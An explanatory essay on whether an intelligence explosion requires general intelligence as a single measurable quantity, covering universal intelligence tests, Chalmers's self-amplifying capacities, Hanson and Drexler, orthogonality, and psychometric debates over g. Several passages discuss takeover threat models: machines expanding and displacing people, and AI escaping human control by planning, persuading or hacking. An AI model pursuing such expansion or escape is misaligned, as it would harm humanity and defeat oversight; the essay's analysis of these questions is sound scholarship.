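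With infinitely many voters, there are fair rules without a dictator, but mathematicians can only prove that they exist, not write one down. There are many such rules, and they can give different answers about which of two agents is more intelligent. Alexander thinks the choice of rule may reflect hidden questions of value. For example, if environments can punish as well as reward, an agent that stops once it has earned enough may be better or worse than one that carries on, depending on how much one dislikes risk.

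General intelligence can be defined without a list of problems, but only after someone has chosen how to weight all the possible ones. This weakens the measure more than it weakens the intelligence explosion argument, which concerns machines in this world. Many weightings that give doing nothing a high score involve punishments that nobody has reason to expect here. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that agents with built-in knowledge of Earth can do better here than AIXI, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. A self-driving car's software would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

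### Tests that sample random programs

Experiments can test whether natural reference computers agree in practice. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the formula into a test that a computer can run. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. Short programs turn up more often, so simple environments get more weight without anyone having to calculate K. Legg and Veness discarded programs that took too long to run and ran each of the others twice, the second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

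They tested most agents on 10,000 samples. In the longest runs, of 100,000 turns each, the ranking from lowest to highest was:

1. Random, which acts at random.
2. Freq, which usually picks the action with the best average reward and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0), which learns the value of each action in each situation.
4. Q(λ), which also gives credit to earlier actions that led to a reward.
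5. HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate as well.
6. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI that learns a model of its environment and simulates possible futures.

Legg and Veness expected this order. In shorter runs, MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learned slowly, while the other agents kept their order. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations per turn raised its score consistently, but giving it a longer memory seemed to stop helping at a depth of eight. Small changes to the reference computer, such as using 2, 10 or 20 tape symbols instead of 5, made little difference to the results. This is some evidence that a natural computer gives sensible results, but BF was the only one Legg and Veness tried, and they tested only simple learning programs.

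José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a universal intelligence test in 2010, meant for machines, animals and even extraterrestrial life. According to Legg and Veness, this work also involved sampling environments and suggested zero as the baseline for random behaviour. In 2011, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe worked with Javier Insa-Cabrera and others on a test that both people and programs could take, set in small worlds with three, six or nine randomly connected states. People did no better than a simple Q-learning program. Legg and Veness suspect this was because algorithms are well suited to such random patterns. The result could also support Chollet's view that human intelligence is specialised, since people lost their advantage when the problems no longer resembled those of human life.

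Almost 40% of the sampled programs had ten symbols or fewer, and Legg and Veness found that programs with fewer than five did not produce very interesting environments. Programs of 20 symbols or more still made up a significant share of the total weight, so complex environments affect the score as a group, even though each one has almost no effect. If the shortest description of AI research as an environment took 1,000 bits, its weight would be 2^−1000, or about 10^−301. A machine could therefore go from useless to superb at designing AI systems, and so begin Good's loop, with almost no change in its universal intelligence score unless it also improved at many other things.

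### A score that cannot pass 1

No agent can have a universal intelligence above 1, because Legg and Hutter chose to cap the rewards. AIXI has the maximum score, which is slightly below 1. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers the objection that an intelligence explosion must therefore be impossible. The cap limits the score in the same way that exam marks cannot exceed 100% however much the students learn, so we cannot infer from it how much better than people a machine could be.

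Hutter uses games to illustrate an upper limit on intelligence. If tic-tac-toe were the only activity in the world, nothing could be more intelligent than a competent player, because a perfect strategy exists and is easy to learn. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching to the end of every game is infeasible, so chess programs can keep getting closer to the limit without reaching it.

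Suppose that perfect chess has an intelligence of 1 and that the best program at time t has an intelligence of t. Its intelligence reaches 1 at time 1 without an explosion. If we instead measure intelligence as 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, the same programs score 10 at time 0.9, 100 at time 0.99 and 1,000 at time 0.999, and the score goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible and doubts that the growth on the second scale would be a real explosion. The programs play the same moves on either scale, so the choice of scale cannot settle how much they have improved, which depends on what the improvement lets them do.

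A small gain near the limit can matter a lot. If a project has 100 steps that all have to succeed, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes about 13% of such projects. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. Hutter similarly argues that when agents close to AIXI compete, a tiny advantage could decide which of them survives or gains power.

A small gain in an agent's score can also mean almost nothing. Mastering an environment with a 30-bit description adds at most about a billionth to the score, because that is the environment's weight. Earning slightly more in a trivial button game could add just as much.

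How far people are below the limit matters more than whether a limit exists. Hutter thinks people are probably far below it, but he cannot rule out that they are already close. If they are close, machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people, but not incomprehensibly so. He sees no good reason to think people are close, since people are more intelligent than dogs, dogs are more intelligent than worms, and nothing suggests that the series has to end with people.

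### Speed without intelligence

Legg and Hutter's environments wait for the agent to act, so an agent that thinks for a second and one that thinks for a century get the same score if they choose the same actions. They deliberately left out efficiency, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Their measure therefore cannot detect a speed explosion, Hutter's term for a rapid increase in computing resources. A machine that began doing the same research a thousand times faster would have the same universal intelligence as before.

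Hutter asks who would notice such an explosion. He imagines a virtual society of intelligent programs (insiders) watched by ordinary people (outsiders). If the insiders and their virtual world speed up by the same factor, the insiders notice only that the outside world has slowed down. The outsiders can record events and replay them in slow motion for a while, but they fall further and further behind. The insiders also have reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise. Eventually the outsiders may see only matter turning into computers, with no sign that intelligence is involved. Hutter wonders in what sense an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one.

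Chan and colleagues define an explosion by the speed of AI progress, so whether one occurs in their sense does not depend on the answer to this puzzle. Hutter's analysis is more useful when he considers speeding up an agent but not its surroundings. The agent then has more time to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions. But it also receives less information for each hour of its own thinking, and he suspects that this limits how much it can do. That limit would be one of the bottlenecks that Chollet expects.

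In Hutter's view, if extra computing power only adds more insiders, each of them stays as intelligent as before. A larger society may invent things faster, and it might be more intelligent as a whole, as an ant colony seems to be compared with an ant. But he sees no clear evidence that decisions improve when more individuals take part. He also considers an intelligence explosion implausible if computing power stays fixed, even with better algorithms. He gives little argument for this strong claim, even though better algorithms can let the same hardware do much more.

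### Physical limits and the supernova

Hutter expects the laws of physics to rule out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Some physical theories, taken in isolation, allow infinite computation in a finite time, but he thinks modern physics as a whole poses severe barriers to it. He distinguishes two kinds of growth. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter turns into better and better computers until it becomes "computronium", the best computer that physics allows. In an outward explosion, computers of fixed efficiency take over more and more matter. They can spread no faster than light and must stop when they have used up all the matter within reach.

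Neither limit makes the process harmless. Yudkowsky replies to the inference that it would by comparing the process with a supernova, whose heat is finite but deadly. Hutter, who is more sceptical about whether intelligence would explode, reaches a similar conclusion about outward growth. He expects that people would soon have to compete for resources with machines that surpassed them and would probably have to flee, which would no longer help once the machines were expanding fast enough.

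An argument Yudkowsky made in 1996, which Hutter quotes, shows that a distant limit can make little difference. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that AI systems as capable as people take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These periods add up to four years, at which point the speed would be infinite.

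That last step is physically impossible. If a physical limit stops the process after 20 doublings, the machines will be about a million times faster than at the start, and they will reach that speed about two minutes before the four years are up. If the limit comes after only three doublings, they will be eight times faster after three and a half years, which is much less alarming.

The argument also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of research as the last and that research consists only of thinking. If either assumption fails, progress could slow long before it reaches physical limits. Hutter accepts that engineering difficulties and other obstacles could stop the process early, but he thinks today's computers are so far from those limits that turning the whole planet into computronium would still produce a vastly different world.

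## Philosophical arguments on whether an explosion needs one quantity

Legg and Hutter's measure reduces general intelligence to one number, but that number depends on the weight given to each environment. This matters for an intelligence explosion if the explosion is defined as growth in a single quantity called intelligence, because critics can then reject it by showing that no such quantity exists. Defenders who say that growth in a narrower ability is enough have to name that ability and explain why anything else would change along with it.

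A useful way to test the arguments on both sides is to imagine a machine that designs AI systems better than people can. The systems it designs are even better at designing AI systems, but no machine in the series improves on the one before it at anything else, such as medicine or chess.

### Growth without a scale

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad, who expects diminishing returns to self-improvement, divides the hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The quantity he examines is the general intelligence of artificial agents.

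Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that this quantity exists. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but they think there is no correct way to sort goals and environments into types or to weight those types. Someone could choose types and weights, add a penalty for being hopeless at something important, and give a system a score of 3.56, but another model about as plausible would give a very different score. Human vision, for example, takes extremely complex processing, so leaving it out would ignore a large part of human cognition. Including it means deciding how much it counts relative to solving verbal puzzles.

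Most of their paper is about how to judge AI systems, but one passage applies the argument to the intelligence explosion. A graph of exponential growth might have time on one axis and intelligence on the other. If nobody can rank intelligences, there is nothing to plot on the second axis, so whatever grows exponentially can't be intelligence.

Even an agreed ranking of machines by intelligence isn't enough to show that intelligence grows exponentially. Suppose everyone agrees that machine B is more intelligent than A, and C more than B. They could label A, B and C as 1, 2 and 4, or as 1, 2 and 3, and only the first set of labels looks exponential. Hutter's two scales for chess programs raise the same problem.

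An explosion doesn't have to be exponential growth in a score, though. Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it outscores them however those activities are weighted. Suppose a machine scores 10 at AI design, 10 at proving theorems and 10 at diagnosing disease. A successor that scores 20 at each is better whatever the weights. A successor that scores 40, 10 and 8 is better if the three count equally, but worse if diagnosis has nearly all the weight.

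Chilson and Schwitzgebel think machines are unlikely to surpass people at everything. They expect AI systems to have "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy, because the systems' architecture is very different from that of brains. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires only that a machine greatly exceed people in "virtually all domains of interest". The weighting problem arises again here, because the number of exceptions depends on how one divides up the domains. For example, handling objects with five fingers could count as one domain or twenty.

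The imaginary machine can still improve. A single skill can have its own unit, such as the computing power a system needs to finish a fixed design task. If each generation needs half as much as the last, efficiency at that task grows exponentially, and measuring it doesn't require comparing skill in medicine with skill in chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument implies only that this is not exponential growth in intelligence.

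Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a similar case in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of acorns. He also denied that people have general-purpose minds. He thought intelligence was only one factor in progress, because curing a disease takes experiments as well as thought.

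The squirrel example shows that a machine could surpass people at science and still be worse than an animal at something else. It doesn't make "smarter" meaningless, because a machine that was better at everything would be smarter in any sense of the word. Kelly's point about experiments is a bigger problem for the imaginary machine, which might have to wait days or months to find out whether a new design works. But this bottleneck, like those in Chollet's essay, doesn't depend on whether intelligence is general.

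### Hanson's betterness explosion

The economist Robin Hanson made fun of the word "intelligence" in a 2011 blog post, *The Betterness Explosion*. He imagined someone discovering a grand theory of betterness and using it to get better at making things better, then better at that, until they could improve everything. The story is absurd because a better cup of tea and a better car have almost nothing in common except the word "better". Hanson thought "intelligence" was a similarly vague word for many different mental skills, and that people who expect an explosion treat it as one thing that can improve itself.

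Readers of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, disputed the comparison. One quoted him as replying that theories of betterness "can exist, but are unlikely to add great power". Another objection was that no single mechanism could underlie every kind of betterness, but one could well underlie every kind of intelligent behaviour, in which case improving it would improve them all.

This seems a fair reply, since the same brain does arithmetic, reads maps and plans dinner. But it shows only that skills could share a mechanism, not how much they share. If most of what makes someone good at maths is knowledge of maths, improving the shared part won't help them much. The parody therefore gives good reason not to infer a common cause from a common name, but it can't rule one out.

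Another reader of Overcoming Bias thought that a self-improving AI could not judge anything more intelligent than itself, and so couldn't tell an improved successor from an insane one. But people can judge systems that surpass them when there is a clear result to check. For example, they rank chess programs that no grandmaster can beat, by having the programs play one another. AIs that design other systems are harder to judge, because testing a designer means testing what it designs. If its designs are also designers, someone has to test their designs too, and so on until a machine in the chain does a job with a result that can be checked. The imaginary machine would need such a job to tell whether it was improving.

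### Chalmers's self-amplifying capacity

The philosopher of mind David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considers the possibility that intelligence is not one thing and rebuilds the argument for an explosion without assuming that it is. He starts with the ordinary version, in which AI+ is AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The step from AI+ to AI++ rests mainly on what he calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that gains in intelligence, or at least gains of some particular kind, "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems".

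Chalmers describes how diminishing returns could prevent an intelligence explosion. A 10% increase in intelligence might lead to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If intelligence starts at 100, it rises to 110, 115.5 and about 118.4, and never passes 122. He thinks the increases are more likely to grow than to shrink, because small differences in design ability among people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. He compares Alan Turing, whose work led to the computer, with an average person, whose work led to nothing comparable. This is weak evidence, because nobody has measured how much better a designer Turing was, and the computer took the work of many people.

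To do without intelligence, Chalmers uses two capacities. G is a capacity that amplifies itself, and H is one that people care about. For example, G could be programming ability and H could be a specific kind of reasoning. He then defines G′ as the highest level of G that a system is able to create in another system. G amplifies itself if two conditions hold:

- People can create a system with more G than they have themselves.
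- Among the systems that follow, G′ rises by at least the same factor as G.

The second condition is the proportionality thesis applied to a particular skill. Suppose that people have a G of 1 and can create a system with a G of 1.1. That system has 1.1 times as much G as people, so it can create systems with at least 1.1 times as much G as the best that people can create, which is at least 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21. The next system can reach at least 1.33, and the one after that at least 1.46. If nothing stops the process, G eventually passes any level.

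The conditions don't have to hold forever. If an explosion means a hundredfold increase in G, they need to hold for only 49 generations when G grows 10% per generation, or 12 when it grows 50%. They also need to hold for only one type of system, as long as people can build that type and it can build other systems of the same type.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) concludes from this argument that the dispute over general intelligence is a "red herring". This is right about G, because the imaginary machine satisfies both of Chalmers's conditions if its skill at designing AI systems grows in proportion, and that skill will then explode even if "general intelligence" means nothing. The proof doesn't show that any real skill satisfies the conditions.

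Hutter mostly agrees with Chalmers's analysis, but says it "cleverly circumvents" a proper definition of intelligence. He thinks we therefore can't learn from it what a society of ultra-intelligent beings would look like.

### How gains could spread

Chalmers holds that H explodes only if it is connected to G by what he calls loose tracking, which means that for every level of H, however high, some level of G guarantees it. If H is medical skill, the imaginary machine fails this requirement because its medical skill is defined as never changing.

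Even when the requirement is met, H, the skill that people care about, may grow very little compared with G. Suppose that both start at 1 and that every tenfold increase in G adds 1 to H. H still passes any level if G grows without limit, so this counts as loose tracking. But increasing H a hundredfold would mean multiplying G by 10^99, which takes about 2,400 generations at 10% growth each. If physical limits stop G after it has grown a millionfold, H will have reached only 7.

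Chalmers has a second way to connect skill at design with H. A system that is good at design doesn't need more H itself if it can create other systems that have more H. In his example, skill at design probably doesn't make a system happy, but it may help the system create happy systems. Similarly, a machine that knows no more medicine than its predecessors might design a program that diagnoses disease.

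Whether the imaginary machine can do this depends on what "designing AI systems" covers. If the machine can design only other AI designers, its progress stays within AI design, and others benefit only by buying cheaper AI designers. If it can design AI systems for any purpose, its improvement could spread to every field where AI systems are useful. Good's 1959 argument depends on a machine of this second kind, because it ends with people handing over the problems of science and technology.

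The gains in design still wouldn't spread evenly, because how much a field benefits depends partly on the field itself. A better designer could build a medical program that learns more from the same patient records. But if nobody has tried a drug on people with a certain disease, the records may not show whether it works, and the designer would have to wait for a trial. A program that proves theorems can check its own proofs, so progress there might be much faster.

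Chalmers calls the extent of the correlations between capacities a "substantive open question". He suspects there are enough correlations to make any explosion interesting, but warns that those found among people need not hold among artificial systems. He considers a lack of correlation a less serious obstacle than the possibility that people or machines will choose not to build more capable successors.

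### Intelligence as a bundle of correlations

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that skills are related closely enough for "intelligence" to be a useful word. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), he compares it to "strength". When people say that Mike Tyson is stronger than someone's grandmother, they mean that he would win at boxing, wrestling, lifting weights and many other things. One word can stand for all these abilities because they usually go together. The word is less useful for comparing Tyson with Arnold Schwarzenegger, because one might win at boxing and the other at lifting weights. It would be worthless if arm strength, grip strength and success in fights were unrelated.

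He argues that mental abilities correlate about as strongly as physical ones do. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college admissions test, correlate at 0.72, and the grip strengths of people's two hands correlate at 0.76. He also points out that GPT-4 did better than GPT-2 on both parts of the SAT. On this view, Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

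Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept much of this, because it doesn't put every mind on a single scale, but they disagree about how far the correlations extend. They see little in common between human intellectual skills, and think an IQ test measures, at best, something that correlates with other abilities in one species.

Scott Alexander then imagines a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become stronger, and he calls this a "strength explosion". He thinks intelligence has already had explosions of this kind, as when people became smart enough to invent writing and could then learn from one another's records. Similarly, an AI system better than people at designing chips could make more computing power available for AI. He claims only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, not that one will happen.

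The example shows that using an ability to increase that same ability isn't paradoxical, but the box works only once. For the process to continue, it would need a second box with a tighter lid, and the first dose would have to give enough strength to open it. This requirement is Chalmers's proportionality thesis in another form. A reader of Astral Codex Ten made a related objection, accepting that AI could become more intelligent over time but not that this amounts to an explosion "in the scary sense".

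The comparison with strength also helps to explain when gains in one skill would spread to others. Steroids make all muscles grow, so they increase both grip strength and leg strength. Exercising one arm mostly strengthens that arm, even though people with strong arms usually have strong legs. Skills can therefore be highly correlated across people even if changing one does not necessarily affect the others.

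AI systems could improve broadly or only at AI design. Astral Codex Ten attributes recent progress to large networks with more computing power and training data, which get better at many tasks at once. If the imaginary machine's successors improved like this, it would be surprising if they got better only at AI design. If they improved by training on AI design alone, or by collecting special tricks for it, their other skills might stay the same or get worse. A correlation between skills across existing AI models can't show which would happen, because developers have usually wanted their models to be good at many things.

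### Many specialised systems

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, described how AI could improve rapidly without any one system having to rewrite itself or have general intelligence. He suggested thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which does a bounded task. Some services would help with AI research, for example by writing code or testing new systems. As they improved, they would speed up the development of other services, including their own replacements. This feedback loop would run through the whole research process, and people could direct it.

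Hanson described something similar in a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, which they later published as a book. One type of tool can help improve another, which helps improve a third, and so on until the last helps improve the first. Hanson thought such cycles contribute to economic growth and sometimes cause rapid bursts of improvement, but that the bursts usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

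This can work without a self-amplifying skill. Suppose one tool writes software and another designs chips, and every year each tool gains a tenth of the other's score. If they start at 100 and 50, they reach 105 and 60 after a year, and 111 and 70.5 after two. The growth of both soon settles at about 10% a year. Neither tool improves itself, and nobody has to combine the two scores into a measure of intelligence. Chalmers's argument also works if two capacities amplify each other.

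Hanson doubts that a "local" explosion will happen. In his description, quoted by Muehlhauser (2016) in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, a single AI system and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, then find a big innovation in the system's software that lets them improve it quickly. A local explosion is more plausible if one ability lies behind most others, because one discovery could then improve them all. If progress needs many specialised tools, different companies are likely to own them, and a company that improves one tool will still depend on the rest. So whether intelligence is one thing may matter more for who pulls ahead than for how fast AI as a whole improves.

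Drexler's services also provide the breadth that the imaginary machine lacks. In his account, AI services can develop new services, so the collection can take on a task that none of the existing services could do. But people would have to ask for a medical service, for example, and provide data and tests for it. Gains would then spread only to the fields where someone had done this work.

### General and instrumental intelligence

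In their 2021 paper *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a different problem with the word "intelligence". They examined a common argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. One premise is that AI will become superintelligent and escape human control. Another, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligent machine's only final goal might be making paperclips.

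Müller and Cannon argue that these premises use the word in different senses. The first relies on general intelligence of the kind people have, which includes the ability to think about one's goals and change them. The second relies on instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. A machine with general intelligence might ask whether paperclips are worth making, while one with only instrumental intelligence would not. But they argue that nothing shows the second machine would become superintelligent in the sense the first premise requires.

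The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in the same year that the argument survives. One problem with Müller and Cannon's contrast is that an ability can be both general and instrumental. It is general if it covers many tasks, and instrumental if it is used to pursue goals without questioning them. AIXI's ability is both, since no agent has a higher universal intelligence, yet AIXI never evaluates whether reward is worth having. A machine that could think about its goals might still keep them. It could understand every argument against making paperclips and still make them, much as people can understand a religion without joining it.

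These replies show that an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on whether a machine would keep its goals, though they don't show that a real machine would. Building a better AI system is a task that instrumental intelligence can handle, so the imaginary machine could become a superb designer without asking why it designs things. But the first premise in Müller and Cannon's argument also includes the claim that AI will escape human control, which probably requires skills such as planning, persuading people or breaking into computers. A machine that improved only at AI design would be no better at these than its predecessors, so even an explosive improvement in design skill would not be enough to support that premise.

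## Correlations among human test scores

Chalmers left open how strongly different abilities are correlated. Psychologists have been measuring this in people for more than a century. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common.

A correlation measures this tendency. It is 1 if scores on one test exactly predict scores on another, and 0 if they don't help predict them. When a sample of Scots took the 11 parts of a Wechsler intelligence test, all 55 correlations between pairs of parts were positive. The lowest was 0.14, between repeating strings of digits and assembling puzzles, and the highest was 0.72, between vocabulary and general knowledge. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* describes it as one of the best-established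 findings in psychology.

The cause of these correlations is much less certain than their existence. If a single ability produces them, general intelligence is a real quantity that could in principle grow. The test scores are much weaker evidence for such a quantity if many separate processes produce the correlations.

### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's results in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling pitches apart. All the correlations were positive. He proposed that each result depended on a general ability, which he called g, and on an ability specific to that subject. In his theory the specific abilities were unrelated, so only g could make results in two subjects correlate.

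This theory makes a precise prediction. A test's loading is its correlation with g, and the correlation between two tests should be the product of their loadings. Suppose that tests A, B, C and D have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Their correlations should then be:

| | Test B | Test C | Test D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Test B | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Test C | | | 0.30 |

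Nobody can observe g directly, so factor analysis infers the loadings from the correlations. If the loadings of A, B and C are a, b and c, their correlations are ab, ac and bc. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives a². Here that is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42, or 0.64, so the loading of A is 0.8. Using C and D instead of B and C gives 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30, which is also 0.64. If the two results had differed by more than chance could explain, a single factor could not have accounted for the table. With real scores the results never agree exactly, so researchers use software to find the loadings that fit best overall.

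Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance in that test (the differences between people's scores) that the factor accounts for. In the example, the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, which average 43.5%. The average for real sets of tests is usually 40% to 50%, though the statistician Cosma Shalizi, a critic of g, gives about a third as typical in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). On either figure, at least half of the variance in a typical test comes from something other than g.

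Spearman's data fitted his theory well. The loadings of classics and French, 0.96 and 0.88, predict a correlation of 0.84, and the actual figure was 0.83. Larger and more varied sets of tests did not fit, because some pairs correlated more strongly than g could explain. Psychologists therefore added group factors for related tests, such as verbal or spatial ones. These group factors also correlate with one another, so most modern models keep g at the top of a hierarchy.

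### The search for independent abilities

In 1938 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed seven primary mental abilities in place of g, but his tests of them correlated strongly enough to produce a general factor. He attributed the correlations to the difficulty of making a test that measures only one ability. J. P. Guilford later proposed as many as 180 separate abilities. When other researchers reanalysed his results and corrected for statistical artefacts, they found the usual positive correlations.

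The best-known theory of this kind is Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences. He lists nine, including linguistic, musical and bodily intelligence, and argues that someone can fail at some and excel at others. Critics replied that several of them correlate. Gardner attributed this to the tests, which share a format and nearly all require language and logic. But IQ scores also correlate with simple measures of reaction time, which require little of either. Critics also object that bodily intelligence is what most people call athletic talent. Counting it as intelligence may well make the correlations weaker, so their strength again depends on which abilities one includes.

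So mental abilities are not fully independent, but one person can still be much better at some than at others. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov, who scored 135 on an IQ test. Only about one person in a hundred scores that high, which would be a strange coincidence if chess had nothing to do with other mental abilities. Yet almost none of the millions of people with similar scores could beat him at chess.

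### Thomson's many small abilities

In 1914 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can seem to reflect one general ability when none exists. Suppose the mind contains 10,000 small abilities, which Thomson called "bonds". They are independent, so being good at one doesn't predict being good at another. Each test draws on a random selection of bonds, and a person's score is the sum of their abilities in that selection. Test A draws on 64% of the pool, B on 49%, C on 36% and D on 25%.

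A therefore uses 6,400 abilities and B uses 4,900. Because the selection is random, B uses about 49% of A's abilities, so the two tests share about 3,136. The correlation between two such sums is the number of abilities they share divided by the square root of the product of their sizes:

3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56

C and D share 900 abilities, so their correlation is 900 / 3,000, or 0.30. The other four correlations also match Spearman's table. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, derives the general rule that the correlation is the square root of the product of the two shares. Each share is the square of a loading in Spearman's version, so the two calculations always agree.

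All four tests share only about 282 abilities. Removing these would lower the correlation between A and B only from 0.56 to 0.54, so they are not acting as a hidden general ability. Shalizi simulated a similar model with 11 tests, 2,766 independent abilities and 1,000 people. Only three abilities entered into every test, yet a single factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and a standard statistical check found that one factor was enough. When he repeated the simulation a thousand times, the factor's average share of the variance was 29%.

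Thomson's argument has a good reply. If we add up all 10,000 abilities for each person, the total correlates 0.8 with test A, 0.7 with B, 0.6 with C and 0.5 with D, exactly as g does. Among people with the same total, A and B no longer correlate. The psychologist Cyril Burt made this objection in 1940, remarking that "a bushel of wheat is still a bushel" even if one insists on counting the grains. Thomson assumed that every bond could contribute to every test, so Tredoux agrees with Burt and considers the bonds to be general ability cut into pieces. Thomson himself said in 1939 that on his theory g was "as it were the whole mind".

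The theories are therefore equivalent as descriptions of test scores, but they imply different ways to improve a mind. If g is a single cause, such as the speed of nerve signals, one change could raise every score. If g is the total of thousands of independent abilities, raising every score would require improving many of those abilities separately. *Measuring mental capacity*, a 2013 comparison by Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, likewise finds the models statistically indistinguishable but radically different as accounts of the brain.

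Tredoux doubts that the bonds could describe the brain. A hard problem often has steps that depend on one another, so using more bonds would not help unless something organised them. This seems right, and it also applies to a machine that gets more computing power without better ways of using it. He also argues that returns must diminish, because Thomson's model makes ability grow in proportion to the number of bonds, yet brain size correlates only about 0.4 with intelligence. This argument is weaker, because a correlation measures only how closely two quantities go together, and a low one is compatible with large gains from a bigger brain.

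### What factor analysis can establish

Shalizi's objection to g goes beyond Thomson's model. If all the correlations in a table are positive, it follows algebraically that every test has a positive loading on the leading factor. He ran a thousand trials with random positive correlations between five imaginary tests, and the leading factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average. This is about as much as g accounts for in real tests, so the size of g alone is poor evidence of a single cause.

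He also applies factor analysis to ten attributes of different models of car. The leading factor is roughly size. Cars that score high on it tend to be longer, heavier, more powerful and more expensive, and to travel fewer miles per gallon. Size is a useful summary of how cars differ, but it is not a component that a mechanic could replace with a better one.

Shalizi also complains that the evidence for g is circular. Psychologists accept a new intelligence test if it correlates well with the existing ones, and then cite such correlations in support of g. Thurstone's tests are a good answer to at least part of this, since he wanted them to measure separate abilities and they correlated anyway. Shalizi does not claim to have proved that g is unreal. He compares factor analysis to a stopped clock, which may happen to show the right time but is no evidence of what time it is.

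Psychologists who defend g can accept some of this. Deary, Cox and Ritchie (2016), in *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*, were responding to a different theory, but they agree that neither statistical nor biological evidence is yet enough to choose between Spearman's theory and Thomson's. They also criticise colleagues who think patterns in test scores can reveal how the brain works. But they point out that Thomson never claimed to have refuted g. He ended his obituary of Spearman with the words "Probably there is a general factor of intelligence". Tredoux adds that Thomson later removed similar concessions from the last edition of his textbook.

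Deary and colleagues look for evidence in the brain. In one study, the general health of white matter, the tissue that connects brain regions, accounted for about 10% of the variance in g. In a later study, white matter health and other brain measures together accounted for 20%, at least in older people. Deary and colleagues suggest that g may have many partly unrelated biological causes, which together make a brain more or less efficient and so affect scores on every test. They describe an earlier theory of this kind by comparing the brain to a cassette player, on which even a good tape sounds bad if the player is damaged.

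This is better evidence than the size of a factor because it does not come from test scores alone. But most of the variance remains unexplained. If g partly reflects brain health, it may explain why some people fall short of what a healthy brain can do without suggesting how to build a mind better than a healthy human one.

Shalizi's research note *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010, last updated July 2025) suggests another possible way to compare the models. Each person would be plotted as a point whose four coordinates are their scores on tests A to D. If g alone determines the expected scores, the points should lie along a line, apart from random scatter, whereas Thomson's model doesn't require this. The test could be hard to carry out because Spearman's specific abilities would also move points off the line.

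### Mutualism and process overlap

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and help one another develop. For example, a large vocabulary may help a child follow an argument, and reasoning well may help the child work out what a new word means.

A simplified version with two abilities shows how this produces a correlation. Suppose each ability ends up at its own natural limit plus a fifth of the other ability's final level. A child whose limits are 10 and 10 reaches 12.5 in both. If the first limit is 12 instead, the child reaches about 14.6 in the first ability and 12.9 in the second, even though the second limit has not changed. If the two limits vary independently and by equal amounts across children, the finished abilities correlate at about 0.38.

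Mutualism works much like Hanson's cycle of tools that improve one another. It would let a gain in one ability spread to others, but only where the first ability helps the second develop. Its critics point out that scores on tests with high g loadings tend to be more heritable, which they think mutualism has trouble explaining.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's. It holds that a test question usually requires several mental processes. Some are specific to a subject, and others, such as directing attention, are useful in many. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that no single process is necessary for every question. According to the theory, test scores correlate because different tests require some of the same processes.

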